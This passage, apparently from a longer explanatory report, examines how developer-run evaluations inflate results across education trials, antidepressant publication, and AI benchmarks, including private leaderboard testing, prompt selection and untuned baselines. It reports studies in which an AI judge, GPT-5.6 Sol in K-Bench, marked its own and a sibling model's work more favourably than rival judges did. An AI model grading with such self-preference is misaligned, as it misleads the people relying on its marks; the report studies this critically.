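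Most of the gap is still unexplained. Gilbert and Soland checked whether it was explained by the number of questions, the test's reliability, the range of difficulty, or gains being concentrated on easy or hard questions, and none of these accounted for it. Over-alignment (too close a match between test and programme) could still be responsible, because measuring unevenness detects only some of it. For example, if a test consisted entirely of material from the programme and pupils improved equally on every question, its unevenness would be zero even though it was as over-aligned as a test can be.

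Differences between the trials could also explain the gap. Only a handful of trials used both kinds of test, so most of the comparison is between different programmes in different places. Nine of the 19 independent results come from trials in India and six from a single American kindergarten curriculum, while only one of the 35 researcher-made results is Indian. When Gilbert and Soland also adjusted for each test's subject, the gap was 0.08 SD with a standard error of 0.05, which is not clearly different from zero. Wolf and Harbatkin's comparison within studies is therefore better evidence that the gap exists. Gilbert and Soland's analysis is more useful for showing that a few unusually responsive questions explain only a little of it.

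### The case for a narrower test

An independent test can also understate a programme's effect. In the worked example above, the programme improved performance on the material it taught by 30 percentage points but raised scores on the independent test by only 0.10 SD. A typical large trial has a margin of 0.12 SD either side of its result, so it would probably not distinguish this effect from zero. A reader might conclude that the programme had failed, even though only two questions on the test covered what it taught.

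Sims and colleagues argue on these grounds that researchers should use narrower tests more often. Trials are rarely precise enough for schools to compare programmes, even on the common scale that is the usual argument for broad standardised tests. A programme with the median estimated effect is statistically indistinguishable from programmes anywhere between the 10th and 70th percentiles. Researchers therefore lose little by giving up the common scale, and they gain a better chance of detecting an effect. The number of pupils a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect, so a trial that expects 0.17 SD on a narrow test needs about a third as many pupils as one that expects 0.10 SD on a broad test.

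A narrow test can also show where a programme failed. An eight-week programme in England trained children's fine motor control, on the theory that children who write quickly have more attention left for what they are writing. Two trials found no clear effect on overall writing, and the researchers also found no effect on writing speed. Without the speed test, nobody would have known whether the exercises had failed to speed up handwriting or whether faster handwriting doesn't improve writing. Sims and colleagues think a small experiment on speed alone should have come first. They put the average cost of a trial by the Education Endowment Foundation, the English funder, at about £500,000, and the cost of one set of laboratory experiments on how students read mathematical proofs at about £27,000.

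They also defend a trial in which 54 mathematics classes did assignments that either mixed topics or covered one topic at a time. A month later the pupils sat a surprise test that the researchers had written to match the assignments, and the mixed-topic classes scored 0.83 SD higher. Because the trial compared two ways of arranging practice, the test is fair by Slavin and Madden's rules if both groups covered the same material.

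The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Slavin and Madden accept treatment-inherent tests for developing a theory or improving a programme, but object when reviewers include their results in ratings that schools use to choose between programmes. Sims and colleagues mostly want narrow tests for checking theories, and doubt that single trials can guide a school's choice at all. A score on one programme's word list is still of little use to a school that wants its pupils to read better.

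Someone other than the developer can also write a narrow test. In Wolf and Harbatkin's data, moving from a broad independent test to a narrow independent one raises the median effect by 0.07 SD, while moving from an independent test to a self-made one adds 0.24 to 0.32 SD. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a difference between medians and the second is an adjusted difference between averages. But it suggests that narrowness alone explains less than half of the inflation, and that a narrow test written by an outsider would make a trial somewhat more sensitive without adding most of the inflation.

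### AI models as graders

If an AI benchmark has an answer key or automated tests, the marker has little discretion. But an open-ended task, such as analysing a scientist's data, has no answer key, so evaluators often have an AI model mark the work against a written rubric. When a developer tests its own model this way, the model doing the marking may also be its own. Many studies have found that AI judges favour their own output, a bias called self-preference. This bias is hard to measure because a model may rate its own text highly when that text is in fact better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes.

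Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, get round this by comparing each judge with the other judges. They work at K-Dense, a company that runs an AI application for scientists. They took 178 requests from its users and gave each one to nine models, which produced 1,602 pieces of work. Three AI judges marked every piece from 0 to 10 with the models' names removed. Two of the judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rival model Grok 4.5, were also among the nine contestants. For a judge $j$, self-preference is

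$$SP_j = L_j - L_{\text{others}}, \qquad \text{where} \quad L_a = m_a(j) - m_a(\text{rest})$$

Here $m_a(j)$ is the average mark $a$ gives to $j$'s work, and $m_a(\text{rest})$ is the average mark $a$ gives to the other models. So $L_j$ is the judge's lead over the other models in its own marks, and $L_{\text{others}}$ is its lead in the other judges' marks. A judge that is strict with everyone lowers both marks in $L_j$, so its strictness cancels out. A better model has a bigger lead in every judge's marks, so its quality cancels out too.

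The published averages give these figures for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Judge | Mark for GPT-5.6 Sol | Average mark for the other eight models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 5.05 | 2.85 |
| The other two judges | 8.11 | 6.09 | 2.02 |

Its self-preference is 2.85 − 2.02, or +0.83 points, compared with only +0.11 for Grok 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself a slightly lower mark than the other judges gave it, but it counts as biased because it graded the other models much more harshly.

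This was enough to change the winner. GPT-5.6 Sol finished 0.42 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the average of all three judges. But as a judge, GPT-5.6 Sol scored Claude Opus 5 at 6.40, while the other two gave it 8.15 and 8.29. Without GPT-5.6 Sol's marks, Claude Opus 5 leads by about 0.1. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, second of the nine, while both other judges ranked it fourth.

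None of this proves that GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong, because no human marked any of the work. The formula also counts any unusual verdict that favours the judge as self-preference, even though there might be sound reasons to value the kind of work the judge produces. Brueckner and colleagues say they can't separate real disagreement about quality from favouritism towards related models.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) made a similar comparison and found almost no bias. Their benchmark tests how models behave under pressure, for example when a user wants help polishing the finances of a business that loses money on every customer. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, marks the behaviour from 1 to 5. On about 450 transcripts, it rated Claude models 0.34 points above the rest. The gap was 0.39 points when GPT-5.2 was the judge and 0.35 when Gemini 3 Pro was, so the judges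 from rival companies scored Claude models at least as favourably as Claude did. After they adjusted for how widely each judge spreads its marks, the remaining bias was 0.01 points.

That result covers only how one judge scored one family of models. It also assumes that the three judges don't share a taste, since a style they all liked would look like quality. Petrova and Burden had people score 50 of the transcripts, and the human scores correlated strongly with Claude's (0.84). The people and Claude agreed much less about which faults the models had shown.

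The results may differ because Petrova and Burden gave their judge specific criteria for each scenario, whereas the K-Bench judges applied one general rubric to everything from chemistry to clinical research. But precise criteria don't always remove the bias. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) had eleven openly available models mark their own and one another's answers to questions about pictures, given the correct answers. After adjusting for each model's ability and each judge's leniency, they found that every model favoured its own answers, by 2.6 percentage points on average and by 12.9 for the smallest model. This bias could arise without any preference for its own work, because a weak model that misunderstands a question when answering may well misunderstand it again when marking. Teja and colleagues also compared the judges with human markers on 400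 conversations. The majority vote of all eleven agreed with the humans 96.0% of the time, against 92.5% for the best single judge.

Hiding the author's name may help only in some cases. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, so there was no writing style to recognise. When the judges weren't told who had made each selection, they stopped favouring their own and slightly favoured others'. When selections of equal quality carried labels, the judges gave higher marks to those labelled as their own and lower marks to those labelled as another's, whoever had really made them. The K-Bench judges didn't see names either, but they read long pieces of work in which a model's style could still show. Brueckner and colleagues recommend keeping the models being tested off the judging panel,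 or adding enough neutral judges to outvote them.

### Benchmarks that developers write themselves

A neutral judge can't correct for tasks that suit one product. A developer might build a benchmark from its customers' requests and also train its model on similar requests. Its model would then have been trained on material like the test's, much as the pupils who repeated Pasteur's experiment had practised theirs, and rival models might not have been. This could happen even without contamination, in which test questions leak into the training data.

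K-Dense built K-Bench in-house but did not use it to grade its own product. The nine models it tested came from other companies and ran without the special tools in K-Dense's application. The benchmark's strength is that its tasks are real requests from scientists, with their original attachments. But the requests were sampled from one company's users in a single week, and K-Dense keeps them private, so outsiders can't run a new model on them. The company also dropped 22 of the 200 requests it had drawn because at least one model did not complete them.

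K-Bench and the other studies of AI judges did not compare benchmarks of the same skill, so they could not measure how much a developer's model gains from being tested on the developer's own benchmark. The double subtraction in the K-Bench formula would work for this too. An evaluator would start with the model's lead over its rivals on the developer's benchmark and subtract its lead over the same rivals on an outsider's benchmark, with both leads in SDs. A positive difference could mean that the developer's benchmark was over-aligned, or that the outsider's was too broad to register a real strength. Results for individual tasks would help distinguish these explanations by showing whether the extra lead came from a few kinds of task that the model had been trained on.

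## Choosing which results to report

A developer can run a fair test properly and report the score accurately, but still make its product look better to buyers than it is by choosing which results to publish based on how they came out. This is called selective reporting. Checking the published studies one by one won't reveal it, because each may be sound and accurately reported.

### The file drawer

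In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the practice of leaving disappointing studies unpublished the "file drawer problem", after the place where those studies end up, according to the textbook chapter *Can you trust the published literature?*

Suppose a programme's true effect is 0.20 SD and many teams study it, each with a standard error of 0.10. Their estimates scatter around 0.20 in a bell curve. Now suppose a study reaches a journal only if its estimate is significantly above zero, which here means above 1.96 × 0.10, or 0.196. The average of the published estimates is then the mean of a bell curve with its lower part cut off, known as a truncated normal distribution:

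$$E[\hat d \mid \hat d > c] = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(\alpha)}{1-\Phi(\alpha)}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the true effect, $\sigma$ the standard error and $c$ the cut-off. $\varphi(\alpha)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $\alpha$, and $\Phi(\alpha)$ is the area under it to the left of $\alpha$. In the example $\alpha$ is −0.04, so the published mean is 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.399 ÷ 0.516, or about 0.28. This is 1.4 times the true effect, although no team did anything wrong in its own study.

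The same formula gives very different results for other effects and study sizes:

| True effect (SD) | Standard error | Share of studies published | Published mean (SD) | Ratio to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 52% | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 98% | 0.20 | 1.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 17% | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 38% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.5% | 0.23 | none |

Reporting only statistically significant results barely inflates the estimates from precise studies of effective programmes, because nearly all of those studies reach significance. It inflates estimates most for weak programmes in small studies. A programme with no effect produces a significant positive result in about one study in 40, but if that study is small, its estimated effect will be larger than the real effect of most good programmes.

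Selective reporting creates an evaluator gap only if developers are more selective than independent evaluators, who also leave some results unpublished. Journals are partly responsible for this selectivity. In 1976 the journal editor Michael Mahoney sent reviewers 75 manuscripts, altering the results so that some agreed with the reviewer's presumed views and others didn't. The manuscripts had the same topic and methods, but reviewers favoured those with positive results and recommended rejecting those with negative results.

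### Antidepressants in the regulator's files and in the journals

Outsiders can rarely see a company's unpublished results, but drug regulators can. A company that wants to sell a drug in the US must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all the drug's mid-stage and late-stage trials. The FDA also sees each trial's plan before the trial starts, so the company can't hide a trial or change its main outcome afterwards.

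Erick Turner and others used these files in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), which covers 74 trials of 12 drugs with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, 24 negative and 12 questionable. According to *In the Literature* (2009), an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 appeared in a form that suggested a positive result, and only 3 were reported as failures.

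Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, using 30 trials with 13,747 patients.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive in the FDA's judgement | 38 (51%) | 15 (50%) |
| Trials that reached a journal | 51 | 24 |
| Apparently positive in the journals | 48 (94%) | 17 (71%) |
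| Effect in the FDA's files | 0.31 SD | 0.24 SD |
| Effect in the journals | 0.41 SD | 0.29 SD |
| Inflation | 0.10 SD (32%) | 0.05 SD (21%) |

Each column compares two records of the same trials, so the inflation comes from reporting alone, not from differences between drugs, patients or doses. This makes the comparison cleaner evidence than one between sponsored and unsponsored trials. It also supports Oostrom's view that unpublished trials cause most of the sponsorship gap for psychiatric drugs.

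Of the 15 newer trials that were not positive, 7 were published openly as failures and 6 were not published. The other 2, both of desvenlafaxine, were published only in a joint paper with a positive conclusion. Its significant result came from handling dropouts with a method other than the planned one. When Turner and colleagues combined the planned analyses of the two trials, they found an effect of 0.10 SD with an interval from −0.08 to 0.28.

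The remaining inflation comes from two of the four newer drugs. Vilazodone had five unpublished negative trials, and its effect was 0.28 SD in the journals but 0.16 SD in the FDA's files. The figures for desvenlafaxine were 0.31 and 0.24. The other two drugs showed practically no difference.

In a second analysis, limited to doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the inflation disappeared, and both sources gave 0.33 SD. This is less reassuring than it seems because, as Turner and colleagues explain, the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials, so the restriction removes many of the failures.

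The fall in inflation from 0.10 to 0.05 SD could be due to larger trials rather than more openness from companies. The newer trials had a median of 440 patients, against 148 for the older ones, and selective publication inflates results less when trials are large. If every trial had two equal groups and only significant results reached a journal, the file-drawer formula would give an inflation of about 0.14 SD for the older drugs and 0.05 SD for the newer ones. The share of failed trials that were published as failures is better evidence of change. It rose from 11% (4 of 37, on a slightly revised count of the older trials) to 47%.

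### Whether registration helped

Many of the safeguards against selective reporting date from the years between those two groups of drugs. To register a trial, researchers enter its design and main outcome in a public database, ideally before they enrol any patients. Anyone can then see that the trial exists, even if its results never appear, and check whether the published outcome is the planned one.

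In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would require trials to be registered in advance. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and created a public database for basic results. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part in the improvement, but also note that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have produced much of it anyway. The same doubt applies to the smaller sponsorship gap that Oostrom found after 2005.

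Null results became more common in large publicly funded trials over the same period. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all with funding from a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, a larger share than among the 25 published later. Registration may have stopped researchers from picking a favourable outcome after seeing the data. But the later treatments may also have been less promising, or ordinary care may have improved enough that a new drug had less to add.

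Many researchers did not register their trials, even after the journals' announcement. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a meta-analysis of 19 studies covering 5,144 trials, estimates that the registered share of published trials rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Posting results is a separate duty, which researchers neglected even more. According to *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, 36% of registered trials from 2007, the year the results database opened, had posted results. For earlier years the share was between 8.7% and 24.5%.

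Even journals that required prospective registration did not fully enforce it. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* examined ten prominent specialist journals with this requirement. One in ten of their trials was unregistered. Among the registered trials, nearly a quarter had registered late, and 15% had registered so late that the researchers might already have seen data on the main outcome. In 26% of trials, the published main outcome differed from the registered one. Unregistered trials reported favourable findings more often, as one would expect if registration restrains researchers. But careless teams might also be less likely to register and more likely to overstate their results.

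So registration has probably reduced the problem in medicine without ending it. It makes missing results visible, but somebody still has to look for them and penalise the offenders. Turner and colleagues report that the US government had left more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law uncollected. They see more promise in Registered Reports, in which a journal decides whether to accept a study before anyone knows its results. More than 300 journals offered this format by 2021, but few major medical journals did.

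### Shelved studies in education

Education has no equivalent of the FDA's files, so nobody can count the studies that developers did not publish. Wolf and colleagues report "some evidence" that developers are more likely than independent researchers to withhold disappointing findings. They add that a developer can influence which findings go into the reports it releases, and they recommend that education researchers register their evaluations in advance.

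Shelving insignificant results could explain most of the education gap. With a typical effect of 0.10 SD and a large trial's standard error of about 0.06, developers' published effects would be 1.6 times as large as independent evaluators' if developers published only significant results and independent evaluators published everything. Wolf and colleagues found a ratio of 1.7.

But developers would have to shelve more than 60% of their trials to produce that ratio. If they shelved only half of the trials that missed significance, the ratio would fall to about 1.2. Shelving therefore plausibly explains part of the gap, but it could explain a large part only if developers hide most of their disappointing trials.

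Researchers can report a null result and still make it look positive. The textbook chapter describes a trial with 216 children that compared a commercial programme, Fast ForWord-Language, with two other language treatments and with general academic lessons that did not target language. All four groups improved by similar amounts, so the trial gave no evidence that any of the treatments worked. But the abstract reported that children in all four groups had improved significantly. The researchers discussed this difficulty in the body of the article, but someone who read only the abstract might well think the trial supported the treatments.

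### Publishing the best of many versions

An AI developer can fill a file drawer in an afternoon. Before a launch it usually has several candidate versions of a model, and it can test them all and publish the best score. If the scores of $N$ versions follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best score is

$$E[\max(X_1,\dots,X_N)] = \mu + e_N\,\sigma, \qquad e_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

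The multiplier $e_N$ is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.25 for fifty. Most of the gain comes from the first ten versions, so a developer doesn't need hundreds of attempts.

Whether this is misleading depends on why the scores differ. If one version really is better, choosing it is good engineering, and customers get the benefit. If the versions are equally good and the scores differ by chance, the whole excess is luck, and it will disappear when someone tests the winner again. In general the scores vary for both reasons, and the part of the excess that is luck is

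$$e_N\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}}$$

Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model on a benchmark whose random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, then reports the best score. If the versions are identical, the best score will be about 3.1 points above the average purely by luck. If their true abilities also have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 4.4 points above the average, and half of that gap will be luck. An outsider who retests the winning version should then expect a score about 2.2 points lower than the developer's, even if both run the test perfectly.

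### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The most detailed evidence on this practice comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, and a 100-point lead over another model corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes between them. The leaderboard has been influential, and a high score looks like independent evidence because members of the public judge the answers.

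Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that the site let developers test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the score of the one they released. On the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for models that work with images. They found none from academic laboratories.

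Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models was appearing in unusually few contests. They disclose both facts. Working at Cohere gives them an interest in the result, but it also puts them in a good position to know how the site treats a smaller developer.

The researchers had no access to the scores of Meta's private versions, so they estimated the benefit by simulation. The paper's summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, which is inconsistent with the gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. By the formula above, the first result implies that the versions' scores have a standard deviation of 65 points, and the second implies 27.

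Singh and colleagues also ran a real experiment, submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the site. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The confidence intervals extended about 21 points either side of each score, which implies a standard error of roughly 11 points, so chance could easily produce a 17-point difference. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would be expected to score about 22 points above their average. This is far less than 100 points, but enough to overtake several rivals.

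In a second test, they submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. This difference is probably partly real, because the two versions had slightly different strengths on other benchmarks. A developer without access to private testing would have had less information for choosing between them.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, rejected much of the paper. It objected that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. Arena's own estimate of the benefit was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also argued that any developer could test several versions, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that helping developers find their best model is good. It added that any inflation from luck quickly disappears as new users vote on the released model.

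Arena is right about the simulation. Its argument about new votes is also correct in principle, but how quickly the inflation disappears depends on how much weight the old votes keep. If a model has 3,000 votes from private testing and then collects 2,000 new ones, and all count equally, its score still contains 60% of the original inflation. Launch publicity also uses the early score.

The software developer Simon Willison raised a different objection, that Arena's first public response skipped the central point, which was that companies could test dozens of versions and quietly withdraw all but the best. This encourages companies to game the leaderboard and keeps the public from learning how often they succeed in building a good model.

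The version of a model that wins votes on a leaderboard may also differ from the one that people can use. Meta's April 2025 entry on Arena's leaderboard was an "experimental" version of Llama 4 that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. Arena wrote that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it added the publicly available version to the leaderboard (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

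Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 it began labeling a score "preliminary" if the model had been tested anonymously, and keeping the label until enough new votes had arrived after the release. This rule is broader than Arena's original promise, which covered only developers that had tested more than 10 models in parallel. But it doesn't say how many new votes are enough, whereas the promise specified 2,000. A developer that wants a score shortly before releasing a model must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

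Arena's April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. A later version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these provisions. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to limit the number of versions tested at a time, such as to three, and to publish every score permanently, but it has done neither. *Celebrating Community Impact*, published under the organisation's earlier name, LMArena, reported more than 300 private tests alongside more than 400 public models.

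Outsiders cast the votes on Chatbot Arena, but for unreleased models the developer decides which results the public sees. Independent judging can't prevent selective reporting unless the evaluator also has the right to publish the results.

### Choosing the prompt

A developer with only one version of a model can still choose among ways of testing it. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so a computer can find texts with similar meanings. Many of these models take a short instruction describing the task. The standard benchmarks, MTEB, score each model with a single instruction per task, which developers may supply themselves.

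Kostiuk and Enevoldsen had AI models write about 40 plausible instructions for each of 11 tasks, checked them by hand, and tested six embedding models with all of them. For most of the models, the published scores tended to be above the median score from these instructions. The standard deviation across instructions was typically 2% to 6% of the average score, but it reached 30% to 45% for some combinations of model and task. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4% of the average, the best of 40 instructions would score nearly 9% above the average.

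Better instructions could also change the rankings. When one model used its best instructions and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. Any of the six models could come first if it used its best instructions and the others used their worst, but this is an upper limit on the effect of selection, because no developer controls its rivals' instructions on the leaderboard.

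A published score above the median doesn't prove that the developer searched for a high score. The developer may have trained the model with the instruction used for that score, or reported the instruction that had worked best during development. Some published scores were far below the median, so a few developers had apparently harmed their own results. The study covered only small models and English-language tasks, and larger models may be less sensitive to the instruction.

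Choosing a good instruction also differs from choosing a lucky run because the gain should last. An outsider who copies the developer's instruction will get about the same score, and so will a customer who uses it for the same task. Customers lose out if they write their own instruction and expect the published performance. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen therefore recommend that benchmarks test several instructions and report the spread of scores.

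### Choosing the benchmarks

The last choice is which benchmarks to mention. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%.

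Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning or, in one case, "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

This makes it hard to compare models from their announcements, but it doesn't show that developers omit benchmarks on which their models did badly. They may omit a test because it has become too easy, because it doesn't suit the product or because a newer one has replaced it. Baack and colleagues recorded which benchmarks appeared in the announcements, but not how the models scored on the missing ones. They also excluded the longer technical documents that accompany many releases, where developers may report more results.

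The effect can still be large. Two models could be equally good on average across 20 benchmarks, with the lead on each benchmark varying by a standard deviation of 3 points. If one developer highlights the five benchmarks where its model led by the most, the average lead on those five will be about 3.6 points. An outsider who reran them would confirm every score and find no evaluator gap. The outsider would have to run the other 15 benchmarks as well to discover that the models are equally good.

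## Weak comparisons and test data the developer already knows

Developers usually promote a new drug or AI model by showing that it outperforms an older one, and they can exaggerate the difference by putting the older one at a disadvantage. They can also test the new product on data it has already been exposed to in some way. Both practices can inflate results even when the outcome measure is unbiased and every result is reported. An outsider who repeats the same test will get roughly the same inflated result, so a small evaluator gap doesn't rule out either problem.

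### A rival drug at the wrong dose

Suppose two drugs each lower a symptom score by 20 points at their best doses. If a sponsor gives its own drug at the best dose and the rival at a dose that lowers the score by only 15, the sponsor's drug wins by 5 points. In general, if $f_B(b)$ is the rival's effect at dose $b$ and $b^*$ is its best dose, the trial overstates the sponsor's lead by

$$f_B(b^*) - f_B(b)$$

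Giving the comparison drug at too high a dose can also help the sponsor. Past a certain point, a higher dose causes more side effects with no further benefit, so the sponsor's drug looks easier to tolerate.

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) reviewed 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotics with one another, looking for designs that put the competitor's drug at a disadvantage. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of them. Two doctors read the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials, with the drugs' names and doses blanked out, and judged which drug had come out ahead. They chose the sponsor's drug in 27. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which company had paid for them.

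Two of the researchers then read the full reports, this time knowing the sponsors. Studies from the mid-1990s had put the best dose of risperidone at 4 to 8 mg a day and found that higher doses brought more movement disorders and no extra benefit. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in one of its own trials. Competitors consistently used more, and several allowed up to 12 mg. With other drugs, the problem was too low a dose. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. Patients on clozapine often averaged less than 400 mg, although earlier studies had found 600 or even 900 mg highly effective in people whom other drugs had failed to help.

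Some trials instead use a lenient standard for success. A non-inferiority trial tries to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, so its designers must decide beforehand how much worse is acceptable. Heres and colleagues found trials that required the new drug to keep just over 60% of the existing drug's effect. If the existing drug lowered symptoms by 20 points, the new drug would pass as long as the 95% confidence interval for its own reduction stayed above about 12 points.

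Heres and colleagues stress that most of the problems were subtle and that they can't prove any of them changed a result. Only repeating each trial with the right doses would show whether they did. Oostrom later compared the same drug pairs under different sponsors and found that adjusting for dose and other recorded features of the trials barely reduced the gap, which is some evidence against a large role for dosing. But an adjustment could miss the problem if it assumed that more of a drug is always better or always worse, since sponsors seem to have chosen doses that were too high in some cases and too low in others.

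Heres and colleagues propose, among other remedies, asking the rival company to suggest the dose and schedule for its own drug. This costs almost nothing, and it gives the decision to the party with the strongest reason to get it right. Leaving such trials to outsiders would have a drawback, because many trials without company funding are too small to detect a difference between two drugs that both work. The treatment groups in the nine trials without such funding had between 9 and 113 patients.

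### An untuned baseline

An untuned baseline in machine learning is like the under-dosed drug in a medical trial. A baseline is the older method that researchers compare a new one with. Most methods have settings that someone must choose, such as how fast the model learns, and researchers naturally spend more time tuning their own method.

The best-of-$N$ formula from the discussion of selective reporting shows roughly how much this can matter. Suppose a new method and an old one are equally good, and each one's score varies across plausible settings with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the researchers try 50 settings for the new method and one for the old, the new method will lead by about 2.25 × 2, or 4.5 points. If they try ten settings for the old method, the lead falls to about 1.4 points, and if they try 50, it disappears. A retest would still show the 4.5-point lead, but users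 of the old method could have had the same gain by trying 50 settings too.

Researchers documented this in several fields around 2020. Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural-network methods for recommending products or films, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple older methods, once properly tuned, beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. (Dacrema and colleagues ran several old methods against each new one, which gave the old side more than one chance to win.)

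In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retested methods for metric learning, which trains a model to place similar images close together. Papers in the field had reported large improvements over methods from the 2000s. When Musgrave and colleagues gave old and new methods the same network and tuning, most performed about equally well. Some of the earlier papers had used a more powerful network for the new method than for the baseline. Many had also tuned their methods on the test images by checking accuracy on them throughout training and reporting the best figure.

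Language model design has a similar history. Narang and colleagues (2021) tested many proposed improvements to the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in one shared implementation. Most did not help, according to *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026), and a 2026 follow-up found the same in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

The researchers ran all these re-tests in fields where they already suspected a problem, so the failure rates may not be typical of machine learning. But the re-tests do show that many of the reported gains came from putting more effort into the new method than into the methods it was compared with.

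### Copied rival scores

Türkoğlu's own study examined a random sample of 40 technical reports published between 2020 and 2026 on open-weight language models (models that anyone can download). In 8 of the 40, the developers reran the rival models under one set-up. In 22, they copied some or all of the rival scores from other reports.

A copied score reflects someone else's software, prompts and time limits. Changing the scaffold alone can move a coding score by several points, so a lead over a copied score may come from the model, the set-up or both.

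Copying a rival's score may not favour the developer, however, because the rival's own developer presumably tried hard to get a good score, perhaps a higher one than anyone else could obtain. Rerunning the rival's model may instead produce too low a score, because the developer tests it with a set-up built and debugged for its own model, which is much like choosing the dose of a rival's drug. The safest course is to publish both figures for each rival and explain any large difference. Otherwise, the developer should at least mark the copied scores, as Türkoğlu recommends.

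Some developers already take more care. Mistral 7B reran all the comparison models in its own pipeline and mentioned an independent human evaluation. OLMoE ran every evaluation itself and tested its model with and without each of its four claimed design improvements.

Across the 40 reports, developers made 73 claims that some part of the architecture or training was new. They backed only 19 of these with a controlled comparison in which only that part changed. They backed another 20 with a comparison in which other things changed too, and offered no comparison for the remaining 34. Those 34 claims may well be true, but a good score for the finished model is weak evidence for any one of them.

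Only 4 of the 40 reports mention more than one training run, and none of the 26 published since 2024 does. This is understandable, because a second run of a large model would cost as much as the first, but it means nobody knows how much of a small lead came from a lucky run.

The sample covers 40 of the 64 eligible reports, so chance should not distort these counts much. Coding errors are a bigger worry, because no human has yet checked the results. Two language models from rival companies read every report, a third settled their disagreements, and a script checked that each quotation existed. The two models agreed well on whether developers had rerun or copied scores. Practice may be worse among closed models, which the study leaves out, and among the 80 of 171 model designs in its source library that had no linked paper to examine.

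### How test data become familiar

A fair comparison still misleads if the test data resemble the data used to build the product too closely. The oldest version of this problem is overfitting, in which a model learns the accidents of its data along with the real patterns. For an ordinary linear regression with $p$ adjustable numbers, $n$ patients and random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared errors are

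$$\text{on the original data: } \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{p}{n}\right), \qquad \text{on new outcomes: } \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p}{n}\right)$$

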